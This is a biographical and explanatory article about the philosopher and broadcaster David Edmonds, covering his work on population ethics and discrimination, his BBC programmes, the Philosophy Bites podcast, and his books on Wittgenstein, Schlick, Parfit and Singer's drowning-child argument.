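# David Edmonds: philosopher, BBC broadcaster and writer on machine ethics

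## How was David Edmonds trained, and what is his position at Oxford?

David Edmonds (born 1964) is a British philosopher, writer and former BBC radio journalist. He is a Distinguished Research Fellow at Oxford University's centre for practical ethics. Practical ethics is the part of moral philosophy that deals with concrete questions such as discrimination, medical choices or the use of technology. Edmonds wrote the bestseller *Wittgenstein's Poker* with John Eidinow. His other books include one on the trolley problem, a set of imagined cases in which one person's death would save five. In 2024 he edited *AI Morality*, a collection of essays on the ethics of artificial intelligence. He hosts the podcast Philosophy Bites with the philosopher Nigel Warburton.

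### Oxford and the question of future people

Edmonds finished his first degree at Oxford in 1986. He also took the BPhil there, a two-year graduate degree in philosophy, with a dissertation supervised by the moral philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit's wife, the philosopher Janet Radcliffe Richards, later supervised his doctorate. As a postgraduate, Edmonds spent a term attending a seminar nicknamed "Star Wars" at All Souls College, Oxford, which Parfit led with the economist Amartya Sen, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin and the political philosopher G. A. Cohen. The four took turns opening the discussion, then argued with one another for most of two hours in front of a packed room. Edmonds described the seminar in *Reason and romance* (2014), a profile of Parfit and Radcliffe Richards in Prospect.

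The dissertation was on population ethics, the study of what we owe to people who do not yet exist and of how many people there should be. Parfit, who supervised it, had more or less created the field, and his book *Reasons and Persons* (1984) was then only a few years old.

The best known of them, the non-identity problem, starts from a case that looks easy. A woman knows that if she conceives now, the child will have a disability, but if she waits a couple of months, she will have a child without one. Most people think she should wait, and the first reason they give is usually that waiting would be better for the child.

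A child conceived two months later grows from a different egg and sperm, and is as much a separate person as a younger sister is. If the woman waits, the disabled child she would have had by conceiving at once never exists, rather than having a healthier life. Suppose that the disability is mild enough that the child's life is well worth living. Then a woman who conceives at once has not made things worse for her child, because that child would otherwise have had no life at all. Nor has she harmed the healthy child she might have had, who does not exist. Nobody is worse off because of her choice, yet most people still feel that she should have waited.

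The problem arises from the natural assumption that whatever is bad must be bad for somebody. Keeping that assumption means accepting that the woman did nothing wrong. Parfit instead held that she did act wrongly, and accepted that an act can be wrong without a victim. He argued that if the same number of people will live whichever option we choose, it is bad if those who do live have a lower quality of life than those who would have lived instead. Edmonds wrote in Prospect that this reasoning seemed watertight.

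Much larger decisions have the same structure. Edmonds gives the example of a country that must choose between conserving its resources and depleting them. Conservation means a somewhat lower standard of living for a while and then, after about 300 years, a much higher one that lasts. The choice also affects who meets whom and when they have children, so after three centuries there may be nobody alive who would have existed whichever policy was chosen. (Parfit illustrated this by asking readers whether they would exist if no one had invented railways and motor cars.) People who inherit the depleted world therefore cannot say that depletion made them worse off, since without it they would not exist. Depletion is still wrong under Parfit's principle, but Edmonds reports that Parfit worried these arguments might weaken people's belief that something must be done about climate change.

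The principle covers only choices between equal numbers of people. When the numbers differ, Parfit's arguments lead to what he called the Repugnant Conclusion, which says that for any population of at least ten billion people with very good lives, some much larger population would be better, even though its members have lives barely worth living. The simplest argument for it adds up well-being. Ten billion people with 100 units each have a total of 1,000 billion units, while two trillion people with one unit each have 2,000 billion. If only the total matters, the second population is better. Parfit plainly disliked this result, as the name shows, but he and other philosophers found it hard to fault the steps that lead to it.

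Edmonds has kept some of these views. In the interview *David Edmonds*, Yeoh (2023) asked him whether he would rather kill five people today or five people in a hundred years. Edmonds narrowly chose the five in a hundred years. He agrees with Parfit that a future life matters as much as a present one, and he would discount future lives only for uncertainty, because an attempt to save someone a century from now may well fail. He decided as he did because people killed today might have gone on to have children, so their deaths could also reduce the amount of future life. This reasoning seems to imply that it is a loss when people are never conceived, and accepting that is a step towards the Repugnant Conclusion.

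### Chicago, Michigan and the doctorate

After the BPhil, Edmonds left academic philosophy for more than a decade and made a career at the BBC. But he told Yeoh that he had "a kind of twin career", and that one of his first radio series, probably in the early 1990s, was about philosophical paradoxes.

Edmonds also held fellowships at two American universities, which he recalls in the acknowledgements to his doctoral thesis, *Caste Wars* (Edmonds, 2003). He went to the University of Chicago in 1993–94, almost a decade before he had his doctorate, as a Harkness Fellow, on a scheme that had also taken Parfit to the United States in the 1960s. His subject there was affirmative action, meaning policies that favour members of disadvantaged groups in hiring or university admissions. He also spent four months at the University of Michigan as a Michigan Journalist Fellow. Short biographies leave these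 details out. An undated one from a Hungarian college, MCC's *David Edmonds*, mentions his PhD and in the same sentence calls him a former fellow of both universities, which makes the fellowships look like academic posts that followed the doctorate.

He submitted the thesis to the Open University, a large British distance-learning university, in August 2003. Its subtitle is "The morality of treating individuals as though they are members of groups". Radcliffe Richards supervised the moral philosophy and Jon Pike the political theory. Edmonds found it deeply objectionable that a policeman should be more suspicious of some people because of their skin colour, yet it seemed to him that some inferences from a group to one of its members must be perfectly rational. He wanted to reconcile these convictions.

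A common explanation of why prejudice is wrong is that it treats a person as a member of a group and not as an individual. Edmonds quotes four writers who say something similar, among them the philosopher Peter Singer and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and he thinks the explanation is close to incoherent. He borrows Singer's example of a landlord who turns away black applicants on the ground that black tenants default on their rent more often. Edmonds then adds a landlord who turns away a woman because she has failed to pay her rent in the past. Hardly anyone objects to the second landlord, but he is also reasoning from a group. He knows little about the woman except that people who have defaulted before are more likely to default again. She could fairly complain that she is not like the others, because she had a run of bad luck that is now over. The racist landlord also does care about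 the individual, since he uses the statistics only to estimate the risk that this particular applicant will default.

So on the usual explanation, either both landlords are wrong or neither is. Edmonds thinks the real difference is desert, meaning what people deserve for what they have or have not done. The former defaulter is rejected because of her own past conduct, whereas the black applicant has done nothing. The blurb of the later book, reprinted by the bookseller BooksDirect, describes a harder case, in which a landlord rejects a convicted criminal because one in four convicted criminals have proved unreliable payers. The criminal has done something, but it may have had nothing to do with rent, and on the landlord's own figures three in four people like him would pay reliably.

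Edmonds treats a job interview as a typical example of his subject. The applicant is in her early thirties, married for several years and childless. The job needs expensive training, and the employer thinks it likely that she will soon have children and go part-time or leave. British law forbids him to take this into account. To show that the worry is realistic, Edmonds cites a 1998 report in *The Guardian* that Flight Lieutenant Jo Salter, whose training as the first female Tornado pilot had cost three million pounds, was about to go on maternity leave. The employer's prediction may be statistically sound, but the applicant has done nothing to deserve rejection.

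Desert cannot fully explain why discrimination is wrong, though. An employer who sorted applicants by eye colour would also be judging them on something they had not done, yet people mind that much less than sorting by sex. Edmonds explains the difference by caste, by which he means a line along which a society is in fact divided. Skin colour is not in itself a worse basis for discrimination than toe size, and in a world divided by toe size, discrimination by toe size would be worse. He says people who think race and sex are special are correct about the world they live in, but "right for the wrong reason", because they suppose that the characteristics themselves make the difference.

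He invents a small principality, Earzop, to show that how much a category matters depends on its surroundings. The authorities assign every baby at random to one of two religions, the Drums and the Aches, and the only consequence is that Drums sit on the right of the temple and Aches on the left. Which religion you belong to hardly matters, but it would matter enormously if the Drums set out to subjugate the Aches, even though the difference between the two would be the same.

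His supervisor, Radcliffe Richards, had approached discrimination differently in *The Sceptical Feminist* (1980), where she considered a rule barring women from driving buses. Her objection, as Edmonds explains it in Prospect, is that the rule fails by its supporters' own standards. They say they believe in hiring on merit, but if women really were hopeless drivers, hiring on merit would keep them out without any rule. Different treatment alone can't be what makes the rule wrong, because every employer who picks one applicant over another treats people differently. The appeal to merit works well against a rule that ignores merit, but less well against an employer whose racist customers would rather not deal with a black assistant. Skin colour does affect what a candidate is worth to that business, so the employer can turn away black candidates and claim to be hiring on merit.

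Edmonds argues that if we want to break down caste, the employer should not give in to the customers, and may even have an extra reason to hire the black candidate. The argument therefore depends on why we should want to break caste down. Edmonds admits that his general principle is not intuitive in itself and needs a defence. The one he gives, which he calls tentative, appeals to autonomy, a person's freedom to shape his or her own life. This defence is the part of the theory most open to objection, because a reader who is not persuaded by it has no independent reason to accept the principle, even though the principle fits most people's judgements about discrimination.

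The thesis became a book three years later. *Caste Wars: A Philosophy of Discrimination* (Edmonds, 2006), published by Routledge, has the same eight chapter titles as the thesis, with two in a different order, and is 145 pages long.

An Indian reviewer objected that a book with this title says very little about India. *Moral insights into caste wars*, in The Book Review, finds only a passing reference to V. P. Singh, the prime minister who in 1990 moved to reserve a share of government jobs for lower castes. The reviewer thinks Edmonds's arguments become vivid only when read against that conflict. The complaint is more about coverage than logic, but it has some force, since on Edmonds's theory the wrongness of discrimination depends on how a society is divided, and India would have been an obvious place to test that. The reviewer also remarks that in India one can easily predict a person's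 view of job quotas from their social group. In his thesis, Edmonds tried to distinguish acceptable from unacceptable inferences of this kind, from group to individual.

### The post at Oxford

Since then, Edmonds has been based at Oxford's Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, which was founded in 2003, the year of his thesis. Lofthouse (2023) notes in *The Man from All Souls* that Edmonds, in his biography of Parfit, calls the centre the natural culmination of a seminar Parfit had taught three decades earlier with the philosophers Jonathan Glover and James Griffin. Parfit had no part in setting up the centre.

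His title there has changed several times, and some sources still give old ones. In July 2014 he described himself in Prospect as a research associate. MCC lists him as a "senior research associate", and RSA's *David Edmonds*, on the website of a London society for the arts and social reform, lists him as a "Distinguished Research Associate". Neither page is dated, but both titles probably date from after 2014. By July 2023, when he spoke to Yeoh, he was a Distinguished Research Fellow, and Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Latest publication*, a notice of *AI Morality* from late 2024, gives the same title.

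His Oxford position is most likely an affiliation rather than a salaried teaching job. Parfit and Radcliffe Richards were Distinguished Research Fellows in 2014, by which time Parfit had reached the compulsory retirement age and given up his rooms at All Souls. According to the RSA biography, Edmonds was still making radio features for the BBC while he was a Distinguished Research Associate. The title connects him with a group of working philosophers, which has led to several of the centre's researchers writing chapters for *AI Morality*.

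The centre has since changed its name. The notice of late 2024 still used "Oxford Uehiro Centre", but a listing for 7 October 2025 on OxTalks, the university's events site, used "Uehiro Oxford Institute". *David Edmonds*, a recent biography from the Jewish Literary Foundation, has "Oxford Uehiro Institute". The OxTalks listing was for the launch of Edmonds's book *Death in a Shallow Pond*, where the other speaker was the Oxford philosopher Roger Crisp. More than twenty years earlier, Crisp had read the whole of Edmonds's doctoral thesis and pointed out its errors.

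## What did he make for the BBC, and how did Philosophy Bites begin?

Edmonds worked for the BBC for about thirty years as a producer and presenter. His early radio series on paradoxes had five, including one about God's power. Can God cook a breakfast so big that He can't eat it? If He can, there is a breakfast He can't finish, and if He can't, there is a breakfast He can't cook. Either way, an all-powerful being seems unable to do something. Edmonds picked this paradox when Yeoh asked him for a favourite. His current biography on the University of Oxford website says that his favourite of all the programmes he made is one with almost the same title.

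The series also dealt with the ship of Theseus. Shipwrights replace its rotten planks one at a time until none of the original wood is left, and the question is whether it is still the same ship. Edmonds doesn't think this is really a paradox, but he finds it useful for thinking about what makes someone the same person over time. He told Yeoh that the puzzle of the bald man is much harder to solve. Losing a single hair can't turn a man with a full head of hair into a bald one, so if he loses his hairs one by one, it seems that he can never go bald. The philosopher Timothy Williamson accepts that losing one particular hair makes the man bald, and holds that we don't know which one.

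### Documentaries and *The Big Idea*

Edmonds went on to make documentaries for the BBC World Service. According to the RSA, he has made programmes in more than 60 countries. In *Dr David Edmonds*, a University of Oxford interview from about 2013, he explained why he kept up both journalism and philosophy. Journalism fed what he called his "dilettante appetite", because he had to read up on a subject quickly and then drop it a day, a week or a month later. In philosophy he could spend years on one or two topics. At the time he spent one day a week at Oxford, where the Uehiro Centre funded his work.

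Biographies nearly always describe Edmonds as an award-winning broadcaster. Neither Oxford nor the RSA names a broadcasting award, although the RSA names the prizes his books were shortlisted or longlisted for. The description may well be accurate, but it doesn't show which programmes won awards or how important those awards were.

In 2017 Edmonds made *Can We Teach Robots Ethics?*. On 12 November 2018 he presented *The Replication Crisis*, an edition of BBC Radio 4's *Analysis*. Psychologists had tried to repeat some of the best-known experiments in their field and had often failed to get the same results. One of the doubtful cases was the Stanford Prison Experiment, in which student volunteers played guards and prisoners. He asked whether listeners could still trust academic psychology. His guests included Brian Nosek and Simine Vazire, two leading advocates of reform, and Diederik Stapel,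 a Dutch psychologist who had admitted inventing data.

Another guest, the social psychologist Stephen Reicher, spoke for about 30 seconds about how academics used to be more passionate about getting things right, and mentioned the Holocaust and some of the field's early figures. Edmonds thought this could fill a whole programme. He pitched it to Radio 4, which immediately commissioned it for *Archive on 4*, the network's only one-hour slot. Sutton interviewed him that December, shortly before the broadcast, in *They were all obsessed with a single question* (2019).

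The programme, *The Science of Evil*, is about five Jewish social psychologists: Kurt Lewin, Serge Moscovici, Solomon Asch, Henri Tajfel and Stanley Milgram. All five lost relatives in the Holocaust, and all except Milgram were refugees. Edmonds thinks they were trying to understand how the Holocaust could have happened, which would explain why they studied conformity, obedience and discrimination. He does not claim that Jewish researchers founded the whole field, and he told Sutton that Gordon Allport and Muzafer Sherif were important figures who were not Jewish.

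Asch's and Tajfel's experiments impressed Edmonds most. Asch found that many people would give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line if everyone else in the room had given it first. Tajfel divided people into groups on trivial grounds and found that they still favoured members of their own group. In his thesis, Edmonds imagined a principality, Earzop, randomly divided into two religions. If Tajfel was right, that division might not stay harmless for long.

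Edmonds wrote and presented *The Big Idea*, a weekly BBC World Service series. In each episode, the person who had developed an idea explained it in about nine minutes. The economist Ernst Fehr talked about why it pays to be fair, and the psychologist Michele Gelfand about why some cities enforce their rules more strictly than others. Other episodes covered whether black women face more prejudice than black men or white women, a question close to Edmonds's doctorate, and whether AI would leave any need for human doctors. The BBC episode guide lists 44 programmes, a few of them compilations.

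The last two new episodes came out on 12 and 19 December 2020. The first was about addiction and how people can crave a drug that no longer gives them pleasure. The second was about how to prepare for the next pandemic.

Nobody seems to have published when Edmonds left the BBC, but it was probably between the start of 2021 and mid-2023. He told Sutton in December 2019 that he was still a BBC journalist for part of the week, and he was presenting *The Big Idea* a year later. By July 2023, Yeoh was describing his three decades at the BBC in the past tense. More recent biographies, such as the Jewish Literary Foundation's, call him a former BBC journalist.

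### A recorder and two laptops

Long before that, Edmonds had started a second broadcasting career with Nigel Warburton, who taught philosophy at the Open University, where Edmonds had taken his doctorate. Warburton was already well known for *Philosophy: The Basics* (1992), an introduction that grew out of his teaching notes, and had been writing a blog called Virtual Philosopher since August 2006. The first episode of Philosophy Bites appeared on 2 June 2007, according to Oliver's early 2014 profile of Warburton in the Oxford Times. The philosopher Simon Blackburn spent 13 minutes discussing Plato's Cave, the story of prisoners who have only ever seen shadows on a wall and take them for reality.

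Edmonds described his partnership with Warburton in "In praise of the podcast", a 2012 post on Oxford University Press's blog. He came from broadcasting and had an academic post on the side, while Warburton was the "bona fide academic" who also did some media work. Both men conduct interviews. Warburton told Oliver that Edmonds edits to a very high standard because he is a producer.

Edmonds and Warburton choose a topic, invite an expert and try to make the conversation clear enough for anyone to follow. Each episode has a guitar riff, a brief introduction and about fifteen minutes of talk, and the median length is 17 minutes. In *Nigel Warburton, Virtual Philosopher*, a profile in The Philosophers' Magazine from about 2013, Warburton said that an episode could take hours to prepare and up to a day to edit. People wrote in asking to be interns or to visit the studio, but the pair recorded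 on a portable machine in borrowed offices, mostly in Oxford and London, and Edmonds edited on a laptop in what he called a small, unkempt bedroom in north-west London.

The podcast is free. In *Philosophy Bites*, Edmonds and Warburton describe it as "currently self-funding" and ask listeners for donations, but some episodes have had sponsors, including the Marc Sanders Foundation, the American college St John's and *The New European* newspaper. The Institute of Philosophy in London has been a partner on some episodes. More recently, the Ideas Workshop, part of the Open Society Foundations, has supported a run of interviews, many of them on philosophy from outside the usual Western canon.

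Philosophy Bites had over a million downloads by March 2008, according to Oliver. Edmonds gave a total of 15 million in 2012, and Warburton gave one of over 20 million by early 2014. The bookseller Abbey's gives over 29 million on its page for *Philosophers Take on the World*, a collection Edmonds edited in 2016. The total was over 45 million in 2024 and is over 50 million in Edmonds's latest biographical notes. These are the makers' own counts, and they don't show how many people listen, since one person may download hundreds of episodes and never play some of them. If accurate, they suggest that downloads averaged about three and a half million a year between 2012 and 2016 and nearer two million a year after that. Edmonds and Warburton also make fewer episodes than they used to. They published 55 in 2008, their busiest year, but only 11 between 11 May and 24 November 2026.

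The podcast's largest audience is in the United States, followed by Britain. By about 2013 it had more than 10,000 downloads in each of 40 countries, and China ranked fifth. Warburton had heard from Americans on long drives, Australians waiting for wildfires to pass, and soldiers in Afghanistan who had argued about battlefield ethics after listening to an episode.

### Podcasts against broadcasters

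This success led Edmonds to argue in 2012 that podcasts like theirs were a threat to his employer. Radio had once been hard to enter because it required a licence to use a small part of the spectrum, costly equipment and trained engineers. A podcaster needed very little of this. Podcasters could also keep to the subject they knew best, publish when they liked and let an interview run for as long as it deserved, whereas a BBC producer had to finish exactly on the hour. If enough specialists covered their own subjects as well as a general broadcaster could, he thought, they would slowly draw away its audience. He expected the BBC and the big American networks to survive, but thought broadcasters would have to concentrate on what small operators couldn't do, such as gathering news or covering live sport.

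His own career complicates the argument a little. Edmonds had learned to make radio at the BBC, and he and Warburton made the podcast in their spare time while other employers paid them. A specialist without a salary or a producer's training would have found it harder to compete. The BBC also made a programme very like Philosophy Bites, *The Big Idea*, a short interview with one expert about one idea, and had Edmonds present it. Still, he was right that a tiny operation could compete. By about 2013, Warburton said, Philosophy Bites often ranked above many BBC programmes in the British iTunes arts chart, though he doubted it would ever overtake *The Archers*, Radio 4's long-running rural soap opera.

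### Books and other series

Oxford University Press has published several collections of interviews from the podcast. *Philosophy Bites* (2010) contains 25. In *Philosophy Bites Back* (2012), 27 philosophers each discuss an important thinker from the past. *Philosophy Bites Again* (2014) contains another 27 interviews. The philosopher Suki Finn later edited *Women of Ideas*, a selection of the interviews with women.

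Edmonds has used the same format elsewhere. He hosts Social Science Bites, in which he talks to social scientists, and Philosophy 24/7, which is about urgent moral and political questions. In *About Philosophy 247*, he thanks the Institute of Philosophy and the Uehiro Centre for lending him recording rooms. He and Warburton made Practical Ethics Bites, most of it in 2014, for British pupils studying philosophy. In it, Oxford philosophers discuss subjects such as euthanasia, abortion and just war. Oxford's podcast site has six interviews from December 2022 in which Edmonds asked researchers about the ethics of pandemics, including who should get a vaccine first when supplies are short.

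### The podcast in 2025 and 2026

Philosophy Bites is still running, and some recent guests are people from Edmonds's past. In January 2026 his doctoral supervisor, Janet Radcliffe Richards, explained what she thinks philosophy is. She suggested starting with how people respond to inconsistencies in their beliefs, and used the sale of human organs as an example. She had taken much the same approach in her 1980 argument about women bus drivers. That September, Nilanjan Das discussed a pre-modern Buddhist critic of the caste system, a subject the Indian reviewer of *Caste Wars* wished Edmonds had taken up.

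Edmonds interviewed the novelist and philosopher Rebecca Newberger Goldstein in June 2026 about why people care whether they matter. In July he interviewed Peter Singer about when it is acceptable to end an innocent life, including an infant's. The episode description includes a warning that some listeners may find it disturbing. The most recent episode, from 24 November, is Warburton's interview with the physicist Carlo Rovelli about the nature of reality.

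They have covered AI only occasionally, and Warburton has done more of those interviews than Edmonds. Warburton talked to Peter Railton about AI and ethics in 2022, and later to Seth Lazar about how political philosophy should adapt to AI. Edmonds did one, a 14-minute conversation with Walter Sinnott-Armstrong about whether AI can help people make difficult moral decisions, in June 2024, the year *AI Morality* came out. No episode from 2025 or 2026 has AI in its title. The closest in subject is probably one from May 2026 with Carissa Véliz, who argues that predictions often look like factual claims but are meant to persuade people that something is inevitable. The Edmonds and Warburton listing for that episode does not name the interviewer.

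### What short interviews gain and lose

Enterprise's *Ears to the Ground*, a brief review, praises the podcast for making daunting subjects accessible to people who know very little philosophy. Warburton thinks the format also tests philosophers. He told The Philosophers' Magazine that when he asks a direct question in ordinary language, some guests can't answer without jargon, and the weaker ones hide behind "coded nods and winks" to their colleagues. He said the really significant philosophers can explain exactly why a topic matters.

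He may be right about the guests he has met, but his claim is a poor general rule. Hegel was significant, and the description of a 2024 episode about him begins with the admission that he is notoriously difficult to understand. A philosopher whose argument needs 400 pages may explain it badly in fifteen minutes without being confused.

James Garvey, who wrote the magazine's profile, thinks a recording can also reveal what philosophers really believe better than their polished prose can, because listeners hear them thinking on their feet. He may be partly right, but the recordings have usually been edited for hours, and Edmonds may deserve some of the credit for how fluent his guests sound. Edmonds has never wanted broadcasts to be as guarded as academic writing. He told Sutton that the most impressive academics worry least about qualifying everything they say, and that a message can be simple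 without being inaccurate.

The drawback is that each interview covers only a small part of a large subject. Garvey asked Warburton whether, after more than 250 conversations, he could see any pattern in the philosophy of the age, and after some thought Warburton said no. Guests also rarely face an opponent, unlike the speakers at the "Star Wars" seminar. They usually talk to one interviewer, who can raise an objection but has little time to press it.

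## What are his main books about, and how do they explain philosophy?

Edmonds had written or co-written eighteen books by August 2026, when the American Philosophical Association's blog interviewed him for its *Recently Published Book Spotlight* (2026). Most of the best-known start with something small, such as a quarrel, a murder or an imagined case, and bring in philosophy as the reader needs it. He told Yeoh that journalists explain the world with stories, and that he likes to combine this with philosophy.

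### Ten minutes in Cambridge

*Wittgenstein's Poker* (2001), which Edmonds wrote with his BBC colleague John Eidinow, is about an argument that lasted roughly ten minutes. On 25 October 1946 Karl Popper, who taught at the London School of Economics, read a paper called "Are There Philosophical Problems?" to the Moral Sciences Club, Cambridge's philosophy society. Ludwig Wittgenstein chaired the meeting and Bertrand Russell was in the audience, the last time the three were in the same room.

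Wittgenstein thought there were no real philosophical problems, only puzzles that arise when people misunderstand their own language. Someone who asks where the past has gone, for example, may be misled by a verb that normally applies to things that move. The puzzle disappears once we see how the words work. Popper disagreed and, by his own account, offered several real problems, including whether we know things through our senses and whether particular observations can support a general law. Wittgenstein dismissed them as not really philosophical. When Popper then brought up the validity of moral rules, Wittgenstein, who had been using the fireplace poker to emphasise his points, demanded an example. "Not to threaten visiting lecturers with pokers," Popper replied, and Wittgenstein threw down the poker and stormed out.

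The joke supports Popper's case less than it seems to. Wittgenstein could agree that people have moral rules and still deny there is a philosophical problem about them. Popper needed to ask what makes a rule valid, but in his story the argument ends before anyone asks this.

Popper published this version in the 1970s, and others who were there remembered the evening differently. The philosopher Peter Geach, who had been close to Wittgenstein, insisted that Wittgenstein had already left when Popper made the joke. If so, the joke amused the audience but did not silence Wittgenstein. Witnesses also disagreed about whether the poker was red-hot, and whether Wittgenstein brandished it or only fidgeted with it.

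Edmonds and Eidinow traced surviving witnesses and compared their accounts. More than fifty years had passed, and some witnesses had been pupils or admirers of one of the two men. Edmonds and Eidinow enjoy the irony that so many experts on knowledge couldn't agree about what they had seen. They also looked at what the meeting meant to each man. Both came from Vienna, but Wittgenstein was born into one of its richest families and dominated Cambridge philosophy, while Popper had spent the war teaching in New Zealand and badly wanted to beat him. Edmonds and Eidinow think Popper probably made the joke after Wittgenstein had gone. He need not have been lying, since he wanted to win so much that he could have come to remember winning.

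Edmonds and Eidinow wrote two more books about famous confrontations. *Bobby Fischer Goes to War* (2004) is about the 1972 world chess championship in Reykjavik, in which the American Bobby Fischer beat the Soviet champion Boris Spassky during the Cold War. Edmonds had played chess seriously until he was 17 or 18.

*Rousseau's Dog* (2006) is about the quarrel between David Hume and Jean-Jacques Rousseau. In 1766 Hume helped Rousseau find refuge in England, but within months Rousseau accused him of a plot. Edmonds and his co-author think Hume, famous for his good nature, behaved worse than his reputation suggests.

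### The end of the Vienna Circle

Edmonds returned to the subject of Vienna, this time writing without Eidinow, in *The Murder of Professor Schlick* (2020). The Vienna Circle was a group of philosophers and scientists who met around Moritz Schlick in the 1920s and 1930s. Popper and Wittgenstein knew members of the Circle but did not belong to it. In June 1936 a former student, Johann Nelböck, shot Schlick dead at the university. Edmonds examines how the Circle became so influential and why it ended.

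Its best-known doctrine was logical positivism, which Edmonds explains in the John Templeton Foundation essay *Moral Thought Experiments and the Shallow Pond*. According to the positivists, a statement is meaningful only if it can be tested or is true by definition. "All bachelors are unmarried men" is true by definition. "All bachelors are smelly" is false but still meaningful, because we could check it. "It was wrong to let the child drown" meets neither condition, so a strict positivist would have to say that it states no fact. An obvious difficulty is that the positivists' own rule doesn't seem to meet either condition.

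Politics, rather than philosophical objections, broke up the Circle in Vienna. Austria had been a dictatorship since 1934, and several members were Jewish or socialist. Schlick was not Jewish, but after his murder some newspapers wrote as if he were, and blamed his philosophy for his death. Germany annexed Austria in 1938, and the new authorities soon let Schlick's killer, Nelböck, out of prison. By then most of the Circle had gone abroad, taking their ideas to Britain and the United States.

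Edmonds told the Spanish interviewer Lomeña (2026), in *David Edmons* (the magazine misspelled his name), that he finds the parallels between that period and today "uncomfortable". One possible parallel is newspapers that make excuses for a political killing. But the Circle's members were living under a dictatorship and then a foreign annexation, so the comparison fits some countries today much better than others.

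He also suspects that logical positivism discouraged philosophers from inventing thought experiments, which he likes, because claims about imagined cases are rarely testable or true by definition. Edmonds calls this an "unsubstantiated theory". It fits the dates, since the best-known philosophical thought experiments of the twentieth century all come from its second half, but his essay also contains a rival explanation. By about 1970, war, civil rights and abortion had drawn philosophers into public arguments, and a new journal, *Philosophy and Public Affairs*, gave them somewhere to publish. That could explain the wave of moral thought experiments even if positivism had no effect.

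### Does it matter what Parfit was like?

*Parfit: A Philosopher and His Mission to Save Morality* (2023) is a full biography of Derek Parfit. In it, Edmonds asks how far a philosopher's character explains his philosophy. Edmonds told Yeoh that he is the only person taught by both Parfit and Janet Radcliffe Richards.

Edmonds had found out how literal-minded Parfit could be while writing his 2014 profile of the couple. In *Derek Parfit and Your Future Self* (2023), an episode of the American radio programme Philosophy Talk, he recalled that he meant to email Parfit the article to fact-check but accidentally sent his rough notes. They were full of half-written sentences, but Parfit took Edmonds at his word that they were the article. Parfit replied that Edmonds couldn't possibly publish it, and attached a long list of mistakes, none of which was in the actual article.

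Edmonds uses a chess club to explain Parfit's view of what a person is. The club meets on Friday nights, serves tea and coffee at eight and has certain rules. Once you know all this, there is no further essence of the club to discover. Parfit thought the same was true of people, who have bodies, memories, habits and plans but no soul or unchanging self behind them. In his view, what matters in survival is psychological connection to someone in the future, and that comes in degrees. I am closely connected to the person I was yesterday, and much less so to the person I was forty years ago. This may be why it seems fair to punish someone for shoplifting yesterday but not for shoplifting as a child.

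It also makes death seem a less abrupt end, and other people less separate from oneself. Edmonds finds this a compelling argument for being less selfish, but he thinks it has an awkward consequence. We usually let people take up dangerous hobbies such as mountaineering because they put only themselves at risk. If my future self is a little like another person, it is less clear that I am entitled to risk his life.

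Edmonds connects these ideas to Parfit's character. Parfit photographed the same buildings in Venice and Leningrad year after year, and had developers remove people and lampposts from the pictures. He was also reluctant to publish philosophy before it was perfect. Edmonds thinks Parfit was a "natural consequentialist", someone inclined to judge acts by how much good they do, no matter who benefits. Parfit could feel as strongly about strangers, including the dead and the unborn, as about the people closest to him.

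One could object that Parfit may have accepted conclusions most people find repugnant only because he was unlike most people. Edmonds told Yeoh that you could also say it makes no difference how Parfit reached them, and that if an argument is good we have to accept its conclusion.

Daniel Kodsi and John Maier take the first side in *Imperfect Parfit* (The Philosophers' Magazine, 2024). They think Edmonds collected excellent evidence but drew the wrong conclusion from it. They argue that when a philosopher leads a very narrow life and denies the importance of things that matter to everyone else, we should expect him to have missed something. Parfit hated disagreement so much that he once fell to his knees in front of a Harvard class and begged them to accept his view. They are therefore not surprised that his second book, *On What Matters*, tries to show that the main moral theories don't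 really disagree. Parfit also wrote that his theory of identity had freed him from the fear of death, yet he worked frantically because he was afraid of dying.

Kodsi and Maier admit that psychology alone can't refute Parfit's claims about death, so their view is closer to Edmonds's than it first appears. Their explanation also fits Parfit's later philosophy better than his earlier work. They accept that he was popular and outgoing when young, and that his behaviour grew more extreme after All Souls gave him a permanent post. By then he had published *Reasons and Persons*, which contains his main arguments about identity and future people. A narrow later life can't explain those arguments, though it may well help to explain *On What Matters*.

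They accuse Edmonds of assuming that Parfit succeeded, or at least was not badly misguided, and of being complacent about All Souls. In their view, the college let Parfit do whatever he liked when he needed limits. Edmonds had been more critical the year before, when he told Yeoh that *On What Matters* was less convincing than *Reasons and Persons* and had persuaded few people who didn't already agree with it. He also thought All Souls might have done Parfit a favour in 1981, when it refused him a job for life until he produced a book. He doubted that a post with so few duties had made Parfit more productive.

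Edmonds said he had become more thick-skinned about reviews, although he still remembered the few bad ones of *Wittgenstein's Poker* better than the good ones. He had no complaint about Simon Blackburn's review of his Parfit biography, *David Edmonds, Parfit* (2023). Blackburn had been arguing against Parfit since at least 2011, and Edmonds recalled that Blackburn was kind about the biography and critical of Parfit's philosophy. Another review annoyed him because the reviewer described Parfit as trying to reconcile Aristotle, Mill and Kant. Edmonds said Aristotle had nothing to do with it.

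### The drowning child

Edmonds has called *Death in a Shallow Pond* (2025) the biography of a thought experiment. Peter Singer, who devised it, asks us to imagine walking past a shallow pond in which a small child is drowning. Nobody else is around, and wading in would be safe but would ruin an expensive pair of shoes. Singer was a young Australian philosopher at Oxford in 1971, when war in what is now Bangladesh drove millions of refugees into India. He read about them in the *Sunday Times* and wondered what people like him owed them. He thinks the idea for the pond may have come from the lake at Worcester College, where Edmonds later studied.

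Everyone agrees that you should save the child. The argument, published in 1972, runs like this:

1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. If we can prevent something bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it.
3. By giving to aid charities, people in rich countries can prevent some of this suffering and death without giving up anything of comparable importance.
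4. So they ought to give.

Singer uses the pond to persuade us of his principle about preventing bad things. Taken literally, the principle requires people to keep giving until another gift would mean sacrificing something about as important as the good it would do. Singer also offered a weaker version, under which they may stop once they would have to sacrifice anything morally significant, but even that would rule out a lot of spending on clothes. The argument doesn't depend on utilitarianism, which judges an act by its total effect on well-being. Singer is a utilitarian, but his principle only requires us to prevent bad things, so someone who rejects utilitarianism still has to answer the argument.

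Edmonds spends the second half of the book on objections, some of them to thought experiments in general. Some critics complain that philosophers treat imaginary deaths as a game. Edmonds replies in his essay that this hardly applies to Singer, who gives away much of his income. Others say our intuitions are unreliable in bizarre cases, such as Judith Jarvis Thomson's story of a woman who wakes up attached to a famous violinist who needs to use her kidneys for nine months. But a child drowning is not a bizarre case. A third group says that every situation is unique, so we can't apply the lesson of the pond to any other. Edmonds thinks that if this were true, we could hardly argue about ethics at all.

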